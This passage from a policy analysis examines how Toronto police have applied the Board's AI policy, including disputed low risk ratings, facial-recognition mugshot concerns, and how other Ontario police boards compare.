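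The Service finished Procedure 17-14, "Artificial Intelligence Technology", in 2024. The Toronto Police Services Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Meeting on Friday May 31, 2024* (2024) lists it as item 7 on the agenda, with a report from the Chief to inform the Board of the procedure's "completion and content". The Chief explained that the Service had looked abroad for an example to follow and found guidelines but no working AI procedure at any public safety organisation, so it had to write its own.

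The public can see much less of the final procedure than of the draft. The Toronto Police Service's (2026) list of all its procedures gives the title of 17-14 and the date 25 June 2024, almost 28 months after the Board approved the policy. The Service's AI page has the responses to the draft but not the final text or the risk questionnaire, and still describes the procedure as "continuing to be developed". Neither page shows whether the Service moved the assessments forward, added a legal review or let outsiders onto the committee. Yet the policy requires the Chief to publish the procedure and "a detailed risk assessment tool" on the Service's website.

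Training has been slow too. In May 2026, Anderson wrote that the Service still needed to roll out training on the responsible use of AI, and that it should be mandatory. More than four years earlier, the Board had made training a condition of using any new AI tool.

### Who checks the Service's rating

The weakest point in the scheme is that the Service rates its own tools, and the rating determines how closely anyone else examines them. A High rating requires a sixteen-item report, consultations, a public vote and two years of monitoring, while a Low rating requires only a notice to the Board after the decision. Even people acting in good faith could rate a tool too low, because many of the criteria are vague and those applying them usually want the tool.

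Under the draft procedure, an all-police committee would have assigned the rating. Brandusescu and colleagues objected that this committee would write its own mandate and decide whether to consult outside experts or affected communities. They called for independent members and mandatory public consultation at the start of each review.

The researchers also criticised the draft procedure for making audits optional. The Board's policy requires the Service to audit how it uses approved tools, but the draft mentioned independent audits only as something a review "could include". They wanted technical audits to test tools for bias, including on data that reflects Canada's population, and annual compliance audits to find out how often staff broke the procedure. Compliance audits matter more for the rating problem, because an auditor could re-rate a sample of tools rated Low or Minimal.

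The researchers imagined Clearview going through the draft procedure to show what could go wrong. Staff would fill in the first form with the company's own claims because they would have no other information. The committee could not force the company to reveal more, and might accept that pictures on the web were "publicly available". The software would pass its technical tests because it works. The Board would then receive a favourable assessment but could not judge how the committee had reached it.

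The example is a little unfair to the policy. By 2022 the regulators' findings on Clearview were well known, and the Board would also receive the privacy commissioner's feedback, the source of the training data and the supporting documents. But it would receive this information only for tools that the Service had rated High or Moderate. For a new product that no regulator has investigated, the researchers' account of how a vendor's claims could be passed up through the approval process is quite plausible.

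Secrecy would make a wrong rating harder to catch. The draft procedure allowed the Service to leave a product and its vendor off the public list if the product was "covert in nature", and to omit details that might affect economic, intellectual property "or other interests". Brandusescu and colleagues wanted publication to be the explicit default, and a vendor's demand for secrecy to count against its product. Saulnier and Konikoff accepted that some police methods need to stay secret, but noted that Canada's scandals over police technology had involved such covert tools. They asked the Service to specify the permitted reasons for secrecy and to let outsiders, perhaps Board members, help decide when those reasons applied. Using Board members seems a reasonable compromise, since the Board can already receive confidential information.

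A panel of independent experts would be a stronger check. A 2021 submission published by LEAF urged the Board to keep seeking advice from technology scholars and advocates, and the consultation also produced a proposal for a standing expert panel to examine the tools. The Board replied that such a panel should be provincial. There is a good case for that, because Ontario's police forces buy many of the same products and few boards have the resources to examine each one properly. But this left Toronto without a panel in the meantime, and the province does not appear to have formed one since. Police boards have continued to write their own rules, including the board in London, Ontario, as reported in Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*.

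## How the policy has been applied, and what other Ontario boards have adopted

When the Board approved the policy in February 2022, the Service was already using several AI tools, and the policy has separate rules for those. The Toronto Police Services Board told the Chief to start at once on a risk analysis of every AI tool in use, finish it by December 2024, and report a summary of the findings. The next step depends on the rating:

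- **Extreme:** The Service must stop using the tool as soon as it identifies it. The Chief must then tell the Board why the tool was Extreme, whom it may have harmed, and which criminal cases it may have affected.
- **High or Moderate:** The Chief must report the tool to the Board with the reasons for its rating. The report must include a plan to pause the tool within three months, evaluate any harm, reduce the risks, and seek the Board's approval to keep using it.
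- **Low:** The Service only has to put the tool on its public list.

A High rating only delays a new tool, but it requires the Service to stop using an existing one, which investigators may use every day. Police who depend on a tool therefore have a strong reason to rate it Low. The policy does not specify how long this pause must last, though ending it before the Board votes would make little sense.

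### The inventory and the amendment

The Service finished its search almost a year early. Dubi Kanengisser, by then the Board's executive director, presented the results in a report for the meeting of 11 January 2024. The inventory had five systems. The Service gave a High rating to NeoFace Reveal, which searches the Service's arrest photographs, and a Low rating to the other four: automated fingerprint matching, a licence-plate reader on parking enforcement vehicles, another on patrol cars, and BriefCam, which searches long video recordings for particular objects or plates.

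At the same meeting, the Board narrowed its definition of AI technology by removing a clause that covered any product needing a privacy impact assessment. Patricia Kosseim had criticised the clause in 2021, but it had remained in the approved policy. According to the Board's *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024*, the Service had searched under the broad definition and found no relevant application that the core definition would have missed, so the Board wanted to spare staff the extra work in future.

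That is a sensible reason, but it describes the Service's software at only one point in time. Kosseim warned that an ordinary product can gain AI features without its users knowing. She recommended that the Service keep rechecking privacy-sensitive tools it had classed as "non-AI" and document how it reached each decision. In 2026 Anderson found that vendors were indeed adding AI features to existing software, which made it harder for the Service to control access to AI.

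### Were the four tools really Low?

Kosseim commented on the amendment at the end of a five-page letter to the Board's chair, Ann Morgan, sent the day before the meeting. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy* (2024), she wrote that none of the four Low ratings was reasonable under the Board's policy. All four tools could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning, which is a ground for a High rating. Fingerprint matching also links biometrics to personal information, which is another ground for that rating. She asked the Board to have the Service either re-rate the tools as High and follow the rules for existing High tools, or reassess them and report back.

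Her argument is strongest for fingerprints. The policy defines biometrics as measurements of physical or behavioural features that could identify a person, which plainly includes fingerprints. Kanengisser had himself called all biometric tools high-risk, according to openparliament.ca. The Toronto Police Service also describes its fingerprint and face-matching systems in nearly the same terms. In each, a "fixed algorithm" compares a print or image from a suspected crime with a police database, and a trained examiner reviews the candidates. Police have used fingerprints for over a century, and that familiarity probably explains the different ratings, but the policy has no exemption for familiar tools.

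A Low rating for BriefCam is also hard to defend, because investigators use it to search video evidence and decide what to do next. The Service's description mentions only objects and licence plates, but the product also offers facial recognition. Police in Thunder Bay, Ontario, described that feature as "very, very limited" and suitable for cases such as a missing person in extreme danger, according to Biometric Update's *BriefCam video search with limited facial recognition licensed by Canadian police force*. If Toronto's version has facial recognition switched on, the biometrics ground applies too.

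The plate readers are a harder case because they identify vehicles rather than people. The patrol-car reader, made by Axon, checks plates against a list of those linked to stolen vehicles, missing persons and AMBER alerts (public appeals about abducted children). A match could easily lead an officer to stop the car and question the driver. The parking reader, Genetec's AutoVu, presumably leads mostly to tickets, but it also looks for stolen vehicles. The policy's test is whether a tool "could be used" to help identify people, even if that is not its main purpose, so Kosseim's reading is probably right here too.

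Her letter does not mention two further problems. First, the Low level covers help with "administrative decisions", and comparing a fingerprint from a crime scene is not an administrative decision. Second, plate readers scan every plate that passes, while the policy's Extreme level includes analysing indiscriminately collected data on a significant part of the population. According to the Service, the Axon reader does not retain plates that do not match. This makes the tool much less intrusive, but the policy's definition of mass surveillance does not depend on how long police keep the data.

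The best defence of the Low ratings is that pausing fingerprint searches across Toronto while the Board considered a mitigation plan might well do more harm than good. That is a reason to change the rule, perhaps by letting the Board waive the pause for established tools. The Board amended the policy that same day but did not change the rule.

### Photographs of people who were never convicted

Most of Kosseim's letter concerned face matching. She feared that the Board would finish reviewing the system on 11 January, shortly before her office published its guidance for police on facial recognition and arrest-photograph databases. The Service and the Board had both commented on a draft in 2023, and she now sent them the final text in advance. The guidance recommends that police:

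- use face matching to generate leads on people reasonably suspected of a serious offence;
- set a minimum quality for the images they search with;
- test the system as a whole for bias and error;
- publish the privacy impact assessment or a summary of it;
- review the database every year and purge records that reflect excessive, discriminatory or unlawful policing.

The guidance goes further than the Board's policy, which does not limit face matching to serious offences. But it only makes recommendations, and the underlying law is unsettled. Symons, Akinremi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Overview of The IPC's Guidance on Facial Recognition and Mugshot Databases* that Canada's laws on identifying criminals do not fully resolve the legal, privacy and ethical questions that facial recognition raises.

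The annual purge matters because the software can match only people whose photographs are in the database. In December 2023, the Ontario Human Rights Commission published *From Impact to Action*, the final report of its inquiry into anti-Black racism by the Toronto police. Kosseim drew on its findings that police charged Black people at a disproportionately high rate, and that their cases were more likely to end in withdrawn charges and less likely to end in conviction. If police keep the photographs after such cases, unconvicted Black people will be overrepresented in the database. They will bear more of the false matches even if the software is equally accurate for every group.

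Nobody outside the Service knows how many such photographs there are. Kosseim noted that courts or prosecutors had stayed or withdrawn 68 percent of charges in Ontario in 2018–19, and that the Service held about 1.5 million arrest photographs in May 2019. She thought it "conceivable" that tens or even hundreds of thousands showed people with no conviction and no outstanding charge. This is a rough guess, because the 68 percent figure covers charges across the whole province, and a person who pleads guilty to one charge may have several others withdrawn. The Service could find the actual number by checking its own records.

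The human rights commission had recommended that the Service delete photographs, fingerprints and other biometric data from charges that did not lead to a conviction. It also wanted the Service to limit its use of AI until it had assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and consulted both commissions and experts on algorithmic racial bias. Kosseim agreed, and suggested deleting the data a short, fixed time after a case ends, such as one year.

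She asked the Board and the Service to take more time over all five systems. The delay would also let the Service complete two audits that Chief Myron Demkiw had discussed in September 2023. One covered controls on the face-matching database, and the other how the Service destroys fingerprints, photographs and records after cases without a conviction.

### Pause or approval?

The Ontario Human Rights Commission wrote to the Board on the same day with a more procedural objection. In *Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy* (2024), Chief Commissioner Patricia DeGuire said it was unclear whether the meeting papers were meant to be the report that the policy requires for an existing High-risk tool. The commission knew of no public assessment of the face-matching system and no planned pause. It said that if the Chief was seeking approval, the papers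 lacked enough information on the pause, the possible harms and the plan to reduce them. If the papers were only an inventory, the commission looked forward to the full report.

The Board adopted the narrower definition the next day, and the four disputed tools are still rated Low on the Toronto Police Service's public list. The list does not show what happened to face matching. The policy requires the entry for a tool rated High to include every report the Chief has made to the Board about it, but the entry for NeoFace Reveal includes no reports and gives no dates for a pause or an approval.

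The entry describes some safeguards. Two trained analysts have access to the system, the Service documents all results, and it discloses the use of face matching for prosecutions. The software also compares images without any other data "to reduce bias". That would stop it from considering a person's address, for instance, but it does not correct for cameras that capture less detail in darker faces. The entry includes no error rates.

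Either the Board approved the system and the Service left a required report off its list, or the Service has kept using a high-risk tool without the Board approval that the policy required the Chief to seek.

### The record since then

By June 2026, the list had grown from five tools to six. The Service is testing the new one, the Toronto Non-Emergency Tool (TNET), made by a company called HYPER. TNET takes basic information from people who call the police about non-emergencies, then gives them guidance, sends them to online reporting or a partner agency, or refers them to a human operator. It does not answer 9-1-1 calls, and if it detects an emergency, it transfers the caller to the 9-1-1 line.

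The Service's Low rating for TNET is at least as doubtful as the four older ratings. People do not always know they are in an emergency, and some will call the wrong number. If the tool fails to recognise the danger, it delays the operator's response, and the policy bans AI that could slow an operator's reaction where lives are at risk. The Service could reply that callers might otherwise wait in a queue, so the tool may get urgent cases to an operator sooner. Test results could show which effect is larger, but because the tool is rated Low, the Service does not have to publish any.

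NeoFace Reveal, which predates the policy, is still the only tool on the list rated High, and none is rated Moderate. The three tools in testing or pilots (TNET, BriefCam and the Axon plate reader) are all rated Low, so none needed the Board's approval. The list therefore includes no new tool that has gone through the Board's approval process.

The list may also be incomplete. An internal order requires staff to get approval from the chief transformation officer, now Colin Stairs, before they use any new technology. But Anderson found that the Service had few technical controls to stop staff from using unauthorised AI tools and did not actively monitor whether they did. An officer could open a chatbot in a browser, much as officers opened Clearview accounts in 2019, and the Service might not find out. Anderson recommended that the Service look into monitoring or blocking such tools. The Service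 agreed in principle, subject to funding, but said that technical controls alone could not realistically prevent the use of AI on the internet. It expects to act on the recommendation by the end of 2028.

The Board is behind schedule too. Its first three-yearly review of the policy was due by February 2025, but in August 2026 the space for a review date at the top of the policy was still blank. In its response to Anderson, the Board committed to reviewing both policing and office uses of AI by the end of 2027. Even if the January 2024 amendment counts as a review, the next one would be due in January 2027, before that new deadline.

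### Other Ontario boards

Several boards near Toronto have written their own AI rules. The Durham Regional Police Service Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) took effect in October 2024. The York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) followed in February 2026, and the Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* (2026) in July. The Peel Police Service Board held three public consultations in late 2025 and outlined a future policy in *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026).

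| Board | Risk levels | Tools that need the board's approval | Tools the police may not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Five, with listed criteria | High and Moderate | Those that meet any of seven specific grounds |
| Durham | None | All AI tools | Those with a serious risk of harm or bias, or to privacy |
| York | Numbered classes | Classes 3 and 4 | Those with a real risk of significant harm to the community, or that compromise the legitimacy of the board or the police |
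| Hamilton | Include moderate, high and critical | Moderate, high and critical | The same as York |
| Peel (planned) | Tiers based on potential impact | High-risk | Those with a high potential for discrimination, mass surveillance or rights violations, unless a rigorous approval process justifies them |

Toronto's bans are the most specific. A company offering York's police a program that predicts who will commit crimes could argue that the benefits were large and the harm manageable, but Toronto bans any product with that purpose. Peel's planned ban is weaker still because it allows exceptions. The Anti-Racism Advisory Committee of Peel Regional Police urged the board to define unacceptable harm and specify prohibited uses.

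Other boards' policies improve on Toronto's in some respects. Durham requires approval for every AI tool, which removes the incentive to rate a tool as low-risk, although its board could spend much of its time on trivial software. York's board must review its policy every year. Hamilton requires a human rights impact assessment as well as a privacy one, and its chief must publish an annual report with figures on effectiveness, bias and compliance.

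Toronto's policy has influenced other Ontario boards. The policies of the Durham Regional Police Service Board and the York Regional Police Service Board do not name Toronto, but both borrow from it. Durham's has the same four options after a chief's report, in almost identical words. York's repeats Toronto's rule that police must assess a tool before they seek a grant or accept it for free. A background note to Hamilton's policy cites Toronto's risk framework and its published inventory, which covered tools the police were already using. The note adds that such a framework "is only credible if it precedes use".

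London's board approved its rules on 16 April 2026, as Global News reported, and drew on the work of York, Peel and Toronto. The rules require "meaningful human oversight" of AI and an annual report to the board on compliance and risk, probably with a public summary. The Niagara Regional Police Service Board took the more formal step of putting its rules in a by-law, *A By-law to Establish the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026).

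The boards are doing this separately because the province has left the job to them. As of April 2026, Ontario had no provincial framework for AI in policing, according to Global News. The Community Safety and Policing Act, which replaced the Police Services Act in 2024, requires each board to provide adequate and effective policing and to set policies for its police service. In its background note, the Hamilton Police Service Board argues that a board cannot fulfil this duty for a technology it has never reviewed. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves each board to choose its own risk levels and bans.

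Ontario's directive on the responsible use of AI, in effect since December 2024, requires ministries to manage the risks of AI, help publish a list of their uses, and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or when AI is involved in a decision about them. The directive also applies to provincial agencies, but not to municipal police boards. City police must still follow the Human Rights Code, the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and municipal privacy law when they use AI. Beyond that, the rules depend on the city. For example, a licence-plate reader needs the board's approval in Durham but not in Toronto.
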